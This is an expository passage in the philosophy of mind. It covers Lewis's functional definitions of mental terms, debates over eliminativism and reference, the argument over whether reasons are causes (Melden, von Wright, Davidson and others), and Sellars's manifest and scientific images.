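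Lewis can now define the mental terms. Pain is the first of the three states that together fit the formula, the desire is the second and the belief is the third. This avoids the circularity that defeated behaviorist definitions, because Lewis defines all the terms at once and his definition of pain refers to the other two states only by their causes and effects. Sellars had denied that anyone could define Jones's concept of a thought in observational terms. Lewis's definition is consistent with this, because it posits inner states instead of reducing them to behavior.

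### An empirical part and an analytic part

The toy theory divides into two claims. One is the Ramsey sentence, that some set of three states fills the roles. The other is a conditional:

∃x ∃y ∃z T[x, y, z] ⊃ T[pain, desire, belief]

This means that if any states fill the roles, then pain, the desire and the belief do. The theory is logically equivalent to the two claims together. Carnap had suggested that a conditional of this form gives a theory's terms their meaning, and philosophers now call it the Carnap sentence.

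Observation can refute the Ramsey sentence. Physiologists might find that a burn sets off a reflex and that what is in front of a person's eyes has no effect on what she does next. But no observation could refute the conditional if the list of platitudes were complete. Someone who agreed that a state in us did everything pain is supposed to do, but still asked whether it was pain, would not understand the word "pain".

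Lewis made one change to Carnap's version. He thought that a detective who uses "X" as a name implies that exactly one set of people fits his story. If no set fits, or more than one does, the names refer to nothing, like "the moon of Venus" (Venus has no moon) or "the moon of Mars" (Mars has two). We understand these phrases anyway, and in the same way "belief" would still have a meaning if there were no beliefs, so an eliminativist can deny that there are any without talking nonsense. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) changed his mind about the case where more than one set fits and suggested that the name might then be ambiguous.

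The definition also explains how everyday explanations can rely on laws that nobody states. If a neighbor says that a woman took her umbrella because she expected rain and wanted to stay dry, he mentions only facts about her. But what he says is true only if she has states that fill the roles of belief and desire, and a state can fill such a role only if it is lawfully connected with behavior. His statement therefore implies the laws that his explanation needs.

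### When the story is slightly wrong

Suppose the detective made a small mistake, and Y went to the attic at 11:37 instead of 11:17. Strictly speaking, nobody did everything in the story, but we would not conclude that X, Y and Z did not exist. Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit the corrected story, so Lewis calls them a near-realization of the original. The names refer to whichever set of people comes nearest to fitting the story, provided it comes near enough and no other set comes equally near. Lewis admitted that near-realization is hard to analyze, but he needed it because scientific theories are often nearly true but seldom entirely true.

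For mental terms he allowed for error by requiring only that most of the platitudes hold. Two out of three would be enough for the toy theory, so it becomes:

(1 and 2) or (1 and 3) or (2 and 3)

If pain turned out not to cause a desire for relief, platitudes 1 and 3 could still be true. But if platitude 3 were false, any state could fill the belief's place, because the other two platitudes do not mention the belief. The rule works only if there are many platitudes about each mental state, so that the state would still have a distinctive role if a few were false.

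Lewis said in 1994 that a mental term can name a state that fits the term's definition imperfectly, and that the state need only play its role typically. This allows for a completely paralyzed man who has a rich mental life but never shows it, and for a madman whose mental states have abnormal causes and effects. A behaviorist who defines pain by what each sufferer is disposed to do has trouble accounting for either man.

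### A good myth

Lewis also retold the story of Jones, whom he called only "some genius", but said it never happened. He held that nobody, even in prehistoric times, introduced mental terms as the terms of a new theory.

Lewis credited the myth to Sellars and called it a good one if our mental terms mean what they would have meant had it been true. A myth can be good in this sense even if it is wildly implausible as history. Lewis imagined one myth in which people define words for color sensations in terms of words for colors, and another in which they do the reverse. Both sets of definitions could be correct even though the two myths could not both have happened. So Triplett's doubts about the ancestors are a much smaller problem for Lewis than for someone who wants the myth to be plausible.

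Lewis assumed as a working hypothesis that the myth is good, and said he had not tested it. As his one piece of evidence, he noted that the platitudes have a "strong odor of analyticity" and that many philosophers have found behaviorism plausible. We should expect this if it is analytic that either there are no mental states or most of the platitudes about them are true. The evidence is weak because a philosopher who thinks the platitudes themselves are analytic can explain more simply why they seem analytic.

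The genius in Lewis's myth also posits states with certain causes and effects, but unlike Jones, he does not model them on speech or train anyone to report them. Lewis left open whether introspection can be mistaken. He noted that one platitude might be that nobody believes she is in pain unless she is. If no set of states could come close to satisfying the theory without satisfying this platitude, then someone who had the state that usually counts as believing she is in pain, without the state that usually counts as pain, would have no mental states at all. Sellars thought that people can misreport their own thoughts, so he would have to treat the corresponding platitude about thoughts as one that holds only for the most part.

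### What elimination would require

Lewis's account allows that there could be no beliefs, but only if no states in people came close to filling the roles. There would then be no desires or pains either, because the theory defines all of these terms together. Churchland complained that folk psychology explains little about sleep or memory, but showing this would not be enough to establish that there are no beliefs.

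Progress in neuroscience might also have the opposite effect from the one Churchland expected. If pain is by definition whatever fills a certain role, and physiologists discover that a certain neural state fills it, then pain is that neural state. We would learn what pain is from this discovery, just as the guests learned who X was from their discovery about Plum.

Lewis thought in 1994 that folk psychology was in "far better shape than phlogiston theory", the old account of burning as the release of a substance. Folk psychology correctly predicts that people will seldom behave in the many bizarre ways they physically could. This success is good evidence that the theory is right about what people do, but weaker evidence that it is right about the states that produce their behavior.

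An example in Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* shows why the difference matters. A butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. It seems to make sense to ask whether one of these beliefs or both led him to this conclusion. Stich, William Ramsey and Joseph Garon had argued that in some connectionist networks, which store information in the strengths of connections between simple units, the question would have no answer. Each item is stored across the same connections as all the others, so no separate state corresponds to the belief about the train. If Clouseau's memory worked like this, a platitude about beliefs would be false even though he behaved just as folk psychology predicts.

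### Whose platitudes, and how near

Whether Clouseau would then have any beliefs depends partly on whether that platitude belongs on the list. The philosopher Andy Clark thought that a single belief could cause an action without being a separate state in this way. He also held that a true believer must have a conscious mental life, which Stich and his colleagues had not required. If specialists disagree about what common sense requires, it is hard to see how a list of platitudes could be common knowledge.

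One could ask ordinary people what they believe about mental states, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there is no evidence Lewis did, and his theory may have influenced his sense of what everyone believes. He needed platitudes that characterize mental states by their causes and effects. People may instead think of pain as essentially a feeling, which happens to make them cry out but could have occurred without that effect. If so, a state could fill the whole causal role and still not be pain. Stich and Ravenscroft add that it is unclear how many people must accept a claim before it counts as a platitude.

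It may not be possible to write the list of platitudes. Morton says in *Folk Psychology* that nobody can state the theory in enough detail to determine when a stronger motive will override a weaker one. Lewis conceded in 1994 that finding the principles takes more than collecting platitudes. By then he thought that people know the principles tacitly, as they know the grammar of their language, and can recognize which explanations conform to them without being able to state them. This is more realistic, but it makes the analytic part of the theory harder to identify, because a speaker who cannot say what a conditional contains cannot tell by reflection that it is true by meaning.

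Lewis did not think there was a precise answer to how closely something must fill a role to deserve the name that goes with it. His example was "dephlogisticated air", the name that eighteenth-century chemists who believed in phlogiston gave to the gas we call oxygen. He thought it indeterminate whether the name refers to oxygen or to nothing. There are still clear cases on either side. In *Naming the Colours*, Lewis (1997) allowed that properties which fill the role of colors imperfectly may deserve the name "quite well enough", but he would not accept a theory on which nobody can detect colors. Similarly, a state that never influenced what anyone did would be a very poor candidate for belief.

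### Stich's doubt about reference

Stich came to think that the problem is more basic than vagueness. Eliminativists infer from the falsity of folk psychology that there are no beliefs, and this inference requires a theory of reference, which tells us what a word refers to, if anything.

If a word refers only to things that fit nearly all of what a theory claims about them, the conclusion follows easily but is trivial, since nobody ever supposed that common sense was right about everything. Most current scientific theories probably contain some false claims too, so by the same standard hardly anything we believe in would exist.

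William Lycan preferred a causal-historical theory, on which a word can refer to a kind of thing that its users have encountered but badly misunderstood. He expected "belief" to refer to some information-bearing state inside us, even if that state has few of the properties we usually attribute to beliefs. On this theory it is hard to see how anyone could show that beliefs don't exist. Stich remarked that we might even have to say that phlogiston exists and is oxygen, and that earlier chemists were wrong about much of it, such as whether burning things absorb or release it.

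Lewis's rule of taking most of the platitudes falls between these theories, and Stich had once thought that the right theory must lie between them. He later concluded that no theory of reference is correct for cases where a theory is seriously mistaken about the things it posits. In such cases, there is generally no fact about whether the theory's terms refer to something it misdescribes or to nothing, so the claim that there are no beliefs would be neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* quotes Quine, who similarly called the distinction between eliminating mental states and explaining them in physical terms "unreal". According to Jackson (2009), in *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference*, Stich responds to the problem by rejecting the step that makes the debate about beliefs depend on a theory of reference.

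Lewis could accept much of this, since he had allowed that "dephlogisticated air" might have no determinate reference. But Stich's conclusion applies only to seriously mistaken theories, and Lewis denied that folk psychology is one. We can know that there are beliefs without a complete theory of reference if most of the platitudes are true. If most are false, Lewis's rule implies that there are no beliefs, but an opponent such as Lycan can reply that the rule is wrong about what "belief" means.

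## The argument that reasons are tied to actions by logic and not by cause

Churchland and Lewis both assume that beliefs and desires cause what people do. So does Jones, who posits inner episodes as the causes of his neighbors' intelligent behavior. In the 1950s and 1960s many philosophers, often influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, denied that beliefs and desires cause actions. They agreed that a woman may take her umbrella because she wants to stay dry, but they thought that this "because" introduces her reason, and that a reason is not the kind of thing that can be a cause.

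If they were right, neuroscience could not replace folk psychology in the way Churchland expects. As Campbell points out, a better causal theory can replace folk psychology only if folk psychology is itself a causal theory. Otherwise a neuroscientist could explain every movement of the woman's arm without contradicting anything her neighbor says about why she took the umbrella.

### Hume's principle

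The argument starts from a principle of the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume wrote that a cause and its effect, considered in themselves, are as distinct as any two things in nature. We cannot infer one from the other just by examining it closely, so we have to learn from experience what causes what. Cam (1978) restates the principle in *The Logical Connection Argument*: if C causes E, we can conceive of either occurring without the other. A spark may explode a mixture of gasoline vapor and air, but we can suppose without contradiction that the spark occurs and nothing explodes. But a man's being unmarried does not cause him to be a bachelor, because being a bachelor partly consists in being unmarried.

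### Melden's argument from the object of desire

In *Free Action* (1961), A. I. Melden argued that wanting and doing are not distinct in the way Hume's principle requires. If the woman's desire to take her umbrella were a cause, such as an inner tension that sets her arm moving, we should be able to describe it without mentioning the umbrella, just as we can describe a spark without mentioning the explosion. But a desire is always a desire for something. If we leave out the umbrella, we describe a tension that could belong to any desire or to none, and if we include it, we mention the very action that the desire is meant to cause. Melden concluded that the connection between the desire and the action is logical and therefore not causal.

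He had argued similarly against the idea that an act of will moves a person's muscles. If all we can say about the act of will is that it produces the movement, our explanation amounts to saying that whatever produces the movement produces it.

Cam finds three different requirements in these arguments. For C to be the cause of E, we must be able to describe C as something other than "the cause of E", to describe it without mentioning E, and to describe it by the properties it has in itself. Melden thought we could not meet the last two for a desire, since we tell desires apart by what they are desires for.

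Melden also argued that learning the motive for an action gives us a fuller description of it. When we learn a driver's motive for raising his arm, we learn that he was signaling a turn. According to Melden, we have not discovered an earlier event that produced the action. He added that a cause could at best explain why the man's arm went up, not why he raised it.

### Von Wright and the practical syllogism

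The Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright developed another version in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971). He used the practical syllogism, a pattern of reasoning that goes back to Aristotle and ends in an action. In the form that Sayre-McCord (1989), in *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes*, gives it, the woman's reasoning would be:

1. She wants to stay dry more than she wants anything that competes with staying dry.
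2. She believes that the best way to stay dry, all things considered, is to take the umbrella.
3. So she takes the umbrella.

As von Wright saw the dispute, defenders of a logical connection believe that the premises of a properly stated practical syllogism entail its conclusion, and causal theorists deny it. His own argument, according to Cam, was roughly that nobody can verify the premises and the conclusion independently, as we can verify a spark and the explosion it causes. To find out whether the woman wants to stay dry, we look at what she does. But to find out whether she took the umbrella on purpose, and did not just gather it up with her coat, we need to know what she wanted and believed.

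This may be too strong. The woman could tell a friend at breakfast what she intends to do, and a camera in the hall could record her doing it. Von Wright could reply that we have to interpret what she says as sincere, which already involves assumptions about what she wants and believes. But those assumptions need not include anything about what she later does in the hall, and Cam thinks that in standard cases we can verify the intention and the action independently.

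Sayre-McCord finds a better reason to believe in a logical connection in the case of the woman who expects rain and seems to want to stay dry, but walks out without her umbrella. If she has not forgotten it or changed her plans, and nothing prevents her from taking it, he thinks we would treat her leaving without it as conclusive evidence that we were wrong about what she wanted or believed. If so, this desire and belief guarantee at least that she will intend to take the umbrella. She will then take it unless something interferes, such as a locked door or a failure of nerve.

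### Davidson's reply

The American philosopher Donald Davidson answered Melden and others in a 1963 paper, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He argued that they had confused events with descriptions of events. Suppose A caused B. We can then refer to A as "the cause of B" and say, "The cause of B caused B." This statement is trivial, but "the cause of B" still refers to A, and A did cause B. The way we describe two events can make a causal statement about them trivial, but it doesn't change whether one caused the other.

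The woman's desire also has descriptions that do not mention the umbrella, such as "the desire she had at ten past eight". Melden could object that this does not tell us which desire it was. But it is unclear why a cause must have a description that identifies what kind of thing it is without mentioning its effect. Cam argues that causes need no such description.

Even the description "the desire to take the umbrella" does not mention the event that the desire causes. Davidson noted that many different movements, at slightly different times, would satisfy someone who wants to turn on a light, so he does not want one particular event. He may also want to turn on the light and fail. The woman could likewise want to take her umbrella and find that someone has borrowed it. The logical connection Melden found is between a desire and the kind of action that would satisfy it, so it does not rule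 out a causal connection between the desire and what she actually does.

Davidson had a similar answer about the driver. We often describe an event by mentioning its cause. When we call a man's injury a burn, we redescribe the injury and also say that heat caused it. The driver's action can therefore be a signal partly because of what led him to raise his arm. Melden had challenged causal theorists to name a mental event that occurs in all such cases and no others. Davidson suggested that this driver noticed his turn coming up, and that a different event might prompt another driver, just as different events cause different bridges to collapse.

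### Having a reason and acting on it

Davidson's main argument that reasons are causes was that people can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not do it for that reason. He imagined someone who is poisoning Charles and wants both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Either desire would make the poisoning intelligible, and the poisoner may sincerely believe that he is acting out of mercy when he is not. Davidson thought the reason he acts on is the desire that causes him to act.

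Melden said that we explain an action by placing it in a wider pattern of circumstances, rules and aims. Davidson agreed that explanations do this, but both of the poisoner's desires fit such a pattern. We already know that cause and effect is one pattern that explains things. Anyone who thinks reasons explain actions in a different way needs to say what it is.

Davidson later acknowledged that causation is not enough. In a 1974 paper he imagined Oedipus hurrying along a road to kill his father. A surly old man blocks his way, and Oedipus kills him so that he can carry on with his plan, not knowing that the man is his father. As with Chisholm's nephew, who ran over his uncle, the desire to kill caused the death, but not in the right way for the killing to be intentional. Davidson doubted that anyone could define the right way using only the concepts of belief, desire and cause. His account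 of "because" is therefore incomplete, although it still distinguishes the merciful poisoner from the selfish one.

### Causes without psychological laws

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré raised another objection. They accepted that ordinary causal statements imply generalizations but denied that statements about people's reasons do. If a man hands over his wallet because someone has threatened him, it does not follow that he would do so again in the same circumstances.

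Davidson replied that a causal statement implies only that some law covers the two events, and this law may describe them in different words. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody would look for a law that connects events on page 5 with events on page 13. Davidson thought it only slightly less ridiculous to look for a law that connects hurricanes with catastrophes. The precise laws would use other concepts. The woman's desire can therefore cause her action even if there are no laws about desires. We can also know that it did without knowing the law that covers the case, just as we can see a rock break a window without knowing which blows break which windows.

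In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson went further and denied that there could be strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events. He accepted that there are useful rough generalizations about them, but thought that nobody could turn these into precise laws without replacing the concepts of belief and desire with others, probably those of physics.

Davidson based this on how we find out what people believe. What a man does reveals one of his beliefs only if we make assumptions about his other mental states, as the failure of behaviorist definitions had shown. We therefore have to work out his beliefs, desires and intentions together, and we have to find him reasonably consistent, because someone whose supposed attitudes made no sense at all would not have attitudes we could identify. Davidson thought that physics has no such requirement of rationality.

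Suppose physiologists found a brain state that had so far accompanied every belief that it would rain. They then find it in a man who says the day will be dry, leaves his umbrella at home and hangs out the washing. If we interpreted his words and actions as rational, we would say that he does not expect rain, despite his brain state. But under a strict law linking that brain state to the belief, we would have to say that he does. On Davidson's view, a physiologist who insisted on the law would no longer be talking about belief.

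Physics also has principles that people would be very reluctant to give up. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first must be longer than the third. Davidson used this example, and thought that we could hardly make sense of length without such a principle. So the role of rationality in governing how we ascribe beliefs does not by itself rule out laws. Davidson also needed the claim that the principles governing mental descriptions and those governing physical descriptions are too different for any strict law to combine the two kinds of description. This claim is plausible, but he admitted that his arguments for it did not amount to a proof.

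If he was right, at least some mental events are physical events. The woman's noticing the dark clouds, for example, is a mental event that helps cause her arm to move. According to Davidson, every cause and its effect must fall under a strict law. No strict law is psychological, so the law that applies here must be physical, and it can apply to her noticing the clouds only if that event also has a physical description. Davidson called this view anomalous monism. It is monist because it holds that mental events are physical, and anomalous because no strict laws apply to them when we describe them in mental terms.

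### Churchland's reply

In 1970, Churchland also held that reasons are causes, but he did not want to give up psychological laws. According to Campbell, Churchland tried to improve on Davidson by stating the law that allows a reason to explain an action. This law of action has six conditions.

Davidson would not have counted this generalization as a serious law. His example of a truism was that a man who wants to eat an acorn omelette generally will if he has the opportunity and no other desire overrides this one. Before dropping a stone, we can check whether it is in a vacuum, and if it is not, we know how to allow for air resistance. But we have no comparable way to tell in advance whether another desire will override the man's desire for an omelette.

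If Davidson is right, the woman's desire to stay dry causes her action, but folk psychology contains no strict laws for a better theory to correct or replace. To argue for elimination, Churchland therefore has to show both that reasons are causes and that the generalizations connecting them with actions are laws.

### Whether what a person wants makes a difference

Davidson's view also makes it hard to see why it matters what the woman wants. Campbell recounts a debate in the journal *Analysis* in which Ted Honderich argued that, on this view, a mental event has its effects only because of its physical properties. The woman's desire would move her arm because it is a certain event in her brain, and it would make no difference that it is a desire to stay dry. Similarly, in Davidson's newspaper example, the hurricane reported on page 5 caused the catastrophe, but it would have done just as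 much damage if the editor had put the report on page 6. Campbell sides with Honderich and concludes that giving someone's reason is not giving a causal explanation.

Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer replied that a mental property can matter in the sense that the event would not have had its effect without it. This distinguishes the woman from the hurricane, since she would have left her umbrella at home if she had not wanted to stay dry. Sayre-McCord agrees that mental properties may be relevant in this sense but doubts that this is enough to show that they explain anything.

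### Explaining actions by their goals

Some philosophers still deny that reasons are causes. Scott Sehon's *Teleological Realism* (2005) gives a teleological account, explaining an action by its goal. Stoutland's *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation* discusses an example in which Joan goes to the kitchen in order to get a glass of wine. For Sehon, this explanation cites the future state of affairs she directs her behavior toward, not an earlier state that caused it. To decide what someone's goal is, we assume that she acts in ways suited to achieving her goals and that her goals have some value from her point of view. These assumptions do not fit a heat-seeking missile or a wasp, but Sehon thinks they fit a cat.

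Sehon answers Davidson's challenge by asking what the person would have done in other circumstances. To find out why the poisoner acted, we can ask whether he would still have poisoned Charles if Charles had been in the way but not in pain. If not, his goal was probably mercy.

This is a sensible way to find out someone's reason, but causal theorists can use it too, since we often identify causes by asking what would have happened without them. It also works less well when either desire alone would have been enough. The poisoner might have acted only from mercy, even though he would have acted from self-interest if Charles had not been in pain. A causal theorist can say that only mercy caused him to act. Sehon would have to explain the difference by some further fact about what the poisoner would have done, and there may be no such fact.

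A second difficulty comes from an example of William Lycan's that Sayre-McCord uses against anti-causal accounts in general. A hollow tin-foil man moves about because someone on a roof is controlling him with magnets. His behavior could be as complex and sensible as anyone's, but he has no beliefs or desires, because there is nothing inside him. Sehon could say that the goals belong to the person on the roof. But it is hard to explain why they belong to that person without mentioning who or what produces the movements.

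Frederick Stoutland had long argued that reasons are not causes. In 2007 he agreed with Sehon that explanations of action do not rest on universal laws, but he rejected two of Sehon's other claims. First, he thought that many intentional actions have no further goal. Someone may wave at a friend across the street just because the friend waved first. Second, he no longer thought that an explanation without laws must be noncausal. He now saw explanation by laws as only one kind of causal explanation, and he counted many explanations by reasons as causal in a broader sense. This brought him closer to Davidson's conclusion, although he still denied that reasons are pairs of beliefs and desires, and held that the reason for waving is that the friend waved.

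### What survives of the argument

Sayre-McCord thinks the usual replies to the logical connection argument all have problems. Some philosophers deny the logical connection, but the case of the woman who walks out into the rain suggests there is one. Others accept the connection and conclude that reasons do not explain actions, but people explain actions by reasons all the time. Davidson's reply leaves it unclear why it matters what a person wants. Some philosophers also concluded from the argument that we explain actions in a fundamentally different way from natural events. Davidson's reply does not address this conclusion, because explanations depend on how we describe things.

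His own solution is that the connection can be both logical and causal. Suppose some iron filings move toward a rock because the rock is a magnet. Before anyone had a theory of electromagnetism, people identified magnets by what they did. If the filings had stayed still under normal conditions, people would have concluded that the rock was not a magnet or that the filings were not iron. Being a magnet is therefore logically connected to moving iron, but the magnet still causes the filings to move. It was also informative to learn that a magnet, rather than a ghost, had moved them.

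Sayre-McCord believes that we pick out wants and beliefs in much the same way, by how they combine to produce action. This is close to Lewis's view that mental terms name whatever fills certain roles. Sayre-McCord thinks this view requires us to reject Hume's principle, but we can keep part of it. The rock and the movement of the filings are distinct, and we can conceive of that rock without the movement, but we could not call it a magnet if it never moved iron under normal conditions. Natural scientists also explain things by their functional roles, so the logical connection does not separate psychology from the rest of science.

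Melden's version therefore fails, because two things can be causally connected even when their descriptions are logically connected. Von Wright's version fails for the same reason if its conclusion is that reasons are not causes. But the observation about the woman in the rain still counts against Churchland's claim that the principle connecting wants and beliefs with actions is an empirical law. According to Sayre-McCord, Churchland thought this law so entrenched that people will accept no counterexamples to it. Sayre-McCord finds it more reasonable to say that a principle this entrenched helps to fix what we mean by wanting and believing.

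On this view, as on Lewis's, wants and beliefs might still not exist. When we say that a magnet moved the filings, we assume that something about the magnet gives it this power, and scientists may or may not find such a thing. Jade turned out to be two different minerals, and the states we call wants could likewise turn out to be of several kinds.

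## Why Sellars kept persons and intentions

In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962), Sellars gave a reason to keep talking of persons and their intentions even if science one day describes human beings completely. Such a reason would matter if scientists found that nothing in people fills the roles of wanting and believing, because we might then expect to give up our talk of what people want and intend. Sellars's reason depends on a contrast between two conceptions of the world and our place in it, which he called images. The manifest image is the refined common-sense picture, in which persons are basic. Scientists build the scientific image by positing things nobody can perceive. Sellars meant both as idealizations, like a frictionless surface in physics.

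### How the manifest image developed

The manifest image grew out of what Sellars called the original image, in which everything was a person. If the wind blew down a house, people thought it had either decided to do so, and might have been persuaded not to, or acted thoughtlessly. Sellars thought that being a person was part of their concept of wind, rather than a superstition added to an ordinary concept. In the original image, being a tree was a way of being a person, just as being a triangle is a way of being a plane figure. People who stopped thinking of trees as persons therefore changed their concept of a tree, whereas someone who stops thinking that a brick is a doorstop keeps the same concept of a brick.

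The change was gradual. People first stopped crediting the wind with purposes but still thought it acted from habit or impulse, like a person who never reflects. Eventually they stopped thinking that it acted at all. Sellars thought the concept of a cause had a similar history. Originally, one person caused another to do something he would not otherwise have done. In this sense most human actions have no cause, however predictable they are. We still use the older sense when we ask what caused a billiard ball to change course but don't ask what caused it to keep rolling straight across a smooth table. Davidson used "cause" more broadly, so he could say that a woman's desire to stay dry caused her to take an umbrella even though nobody made her take it.

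This history is speculative, but Garfield (2012), in *Sellarsian Synopsis*, finds something like the original image in young children, who treat dolls and toys as persons. He thinks this creates a dilemma for Sellars. If children are born with the idea of a mind, it does not come from a community's rules or from a theory like Jones's. If they learn it from adults, who apply it mainly to people, it is hard to see why they start by applying it so widely. The dilemma is less of a problem for the fable of Jones, which describes only one way people could have acquired the idea.

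### Where Jones's theory belongs

People who work within the manifest image can use scientific methods such as experiments and statistics, and can discover that litmus paper turns red in acid. But Sellars stipulated that they do not posit imperceptible things to explain how perceptible things behave. Garfield points out that this seems to exclude Jones, who posits unobserved thoughts, even though thinking is central to the manifest image of a person.

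Sellars nevertheless placed Jones's theory inside the manifest image, even though it introduces thoughts as theoretical posits. In later lectures he explained that Jones posits new activities of persons but no new individuals. A physicist who posits molecules introduces a new kind of thing, whereas Jones only says that his neighbors also do something silently. Sellars also allowed the manifest image to include events that people can introspect, and thoughts qualify once Dick has learned to report his own. This removes most of the conflict if the stipulation excludes only new kinds of basic objects.

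### Why each image seems complete

Physicists, biochemists and physiologists describe human beings in different ways, but Sellars expected their accounts to fit together. For example, a biochemical compound can be a pattern of subatomic particles even if only biochemists have the methods to discover its laws. He assumed provisionally that the science of behavior would fit with them too. In the resulting scientific image, a human being is a complex physical system.

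Scientists rely on the manifest image when they read their instruments and compare results. Defenders of the manifest image conclude that science cannot replace it without destroying its own foundation. Sellars replied that science depends on the manifest image only for its method. Scientists can start from observations of ordinary objects and arrive at an account that leaves nothing out but does not include those objects as we ordinarily conceive them. The manifest and scientific images therefore each seem to offer the whole truth, but they cannot both do so.

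Sellars considered three ways of relating ordinary objects to the particles of physics:

- An ordinary object is identical with a system of particles, as a forest is identical with a number of trees.
- Only ordinary objects really exist, and talk of particles is a tool for finding our way among them.
- Ordinary objects are the way systems of particles appear to human minds.

Sellars denied that ordinary objects are identical to systems of particles because of color. A ladder can be made of parts that are not ladders, since being a ladder consists in having parts of certain shapes joined in a certain way. But every region of a pink ice cube looks pink, however small, and Sellars thought that colorless particles could not add up to this. His argument assumes that every property of a system consists in the properties and relations of its parts, a principle he admitted he had not defended. He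 also rejected the idea that particles are only a tool, because he thought a good theory gives us reason to believe in what it posits. He concluded that ordinary objects are appearances.

The obvious objection, which Sellars traced to G. E. Moore, is that we know chairs exist and have colors. Sellars replied that this argument takes for granted the framework he was questioning. He thought people's whole way of conceiving physical objects was good enough for everyday life but not the best account of what exists. He was not accusing them of mistakes within that framework, such as getting a chair's color wrong. Science can explain why the framework works so well, because ordinary objects resemble the corresponding systems of particles in structure.

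### Why thoughts fit into science more easily than colors

Sellars believed that thoughts, as we conceive them, are less likely than chairs to turn out to be only appearances, because we conceive of thoughts by their role, as we do chess pieces. Someone who follows a chess game by telegraph learns that White has moved a pawn, but not the size or shape of the piece. Similarly, we can know that a woman is thinking it will rain without knowing whether her thought is a process in her brain.

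Descartes argued that thinking cannot be a process in the brain, because we know what thinking is without knowing anything about brains. Sellars pointed out that people knew what physical objects were before they knew about particles, yet Descartes did not conclude that objects can't be made of particles.

Sensations are harder to identify with anything in the brain. We think of a sensation of a blue triangle as resembling the surface of a blue, triangular object in quality, not just in role. However finely we divide a blue expanse, its parts are also blue expanses. A state of a group of neurons does not divide in this way, because we eventually reach single neurons. Sellars had already moved colors out of physical objects and into sensations, so reducing sensations to neurons would have left no place for color. He hoped that a future physics based on continuous processes would count sensory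 qualities among the basic features of the world.

A critic could reply that a brain state can represent a surface as continuously pink without being continuous or pink itself, just as the word "pink" need not be printed in pink. Sellars would answer that seeing pink is more than representing it, since the color seems present to us and not just believed to be there. His view of thoughts does not depend on who is right, because we don't identify a thought by a quality like pinkness.

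### What it means to call someone a person

In 1956 Sellars wrote that "science is the measure of all things", including what exists and what does not. He could still keep persons in his account of the world because he restricted this claim to describing and explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on Sellars stresses that he thought people also use language to prescribe, evaluate and negotiate, and could not do without these uses.

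In the 1962 essay, Sellars asked whether we could construct the concept of a person out of scientific concepts, as we can in principle construct the concept of a chemical compound out of the concepts of physics. He thought such a construction could answer the objection that people have free will, but would still fail because statements about what is the case cannot replace statements about what ought to be. He believed he could prove this, but only indicated how the proof would go.

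Suppose we say that a man wanted to do one thing, thought it his duty to do another, and was forced to do a third. We describe him, but Sellars said that "one does something more". We also treat him as someone with rights and duties, whose conduct we can criticize or excuse. We therefore count him as an actual or possible member of a community. The widest community we belong to includes everyone with whom we can have a meaningful conversation, which could one day include dolphins or Martians.

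A community's principles are intentions its members share, of the form "We shall do actions of this kind in circumstances of that kind". Here "shall" expresses an intention rather than a prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article gives the example "I shall eat a light dinner later". This is a prediction if the speaker only means that his cupboards are bare, but it can also express an intention, which tends to make him eat lightly. A shared intention is more than a private one that everybody happens to have. Someone may intend, as a citizen, that the winners of an election take office, even though he is personally horrified at the prospect.

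"We shall" expresses an intention, so no description of the world can replace it or conflict with it. Sellars therefore thought that we need to join science to the language of intentions rather than choose between them. For example, a community might intend, "We shall give water to anyone who is thirsty." A physiologist could replace "thirsty" with an exact description of a bodily state. The members would then have a better account of when to act, but they would still need "we shall" to express their intention. Sellars admitted that so far people could only imagine fitting science into their lives this thoroughly.

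### Whether science could do without persons

deVries (2012), in *Ontology and the Completeness of Sellars's Two Images*, argues that science could not exist first and be joined to the framework of persons later. People do the describing and explaining, and scientists follow standards for designing experiments and drawing conclusions. They also credit one another for ideas and blame one another for misconduct. Even if a finished theory never mentions persons, nobody could produce or assess it without treating some beings as persons.

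Garfield uses a similar argument against eliminativists, who he says think persons are no more real than storm gods. Scientists aim at knowledge, which requires beliefs and reasons that justify them. So if we gave up beliefs and norms, we would have no reason to accept the scientific image either.

Churchland had already replied to an argument of this kind in his 1981 article. He compared it to a vitalist's argument that anyone who denies the vital spirit refutes himself, since if the denial were true, the speaker would be dead and his words meaningless. The vitalist assumes the theory in dispute, and Churchland thought that people who say eliminativism refutes itself do the same. If there are no beliefs, something else makes statements meaningful. He also denied that norms give folk psychology a special status. Its laws describe how people think, and norms come in because we value many of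 the patterns the laws describe. With a better theory, we might value different ones. On this view, people could rebuild their practices of justifying claims and criticizing conduct in a new vocabulary.

This is a good reply to Garfield. Scientists must be able to tell good reasons from bad ones, but that does not mean they must assess beliefs as folk psychology conceives of them. The reply works less well against Sellars. Valuing a pattern of thinking involves more than describing it. Speakers of the new vocabulary would still have to express what they were going to do and hold one another to it, so they would need some equivalent of "we shall".

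### Intentions as commitments and beliefs as causes

Sellars's followers have divided over which part of his view to stress. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article calls them right-wing and left-wing Sellarsians, though the labels are not political. On the right, Paul and Patricia Churchland, Ruth Millikan and Jay Rosenberg stress his confidence in science as the account of what exists. On the left, Richard Rorty, John McDowell and Robert Brandom stress his view that rules and norms are social and cannot be reduced to anything else. Not all right-wing Sellarsians are eliminativists. Garfield counts Rosenberg among the philosophers who want to keep both the manifest and the scientific image.

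deVries questions the priority that Sellars gave to description. He proposes that we are committed to whatever we have to recognize in order to deliberate and act, just as we are committed to whatever we need for describing the world. Since we cannot deliberate without regarding ourselves as persons, he sees no reason to think that future science will remove this commitment. This seems right about the commitment, but it tells us nothing about what makes a person's arm move.

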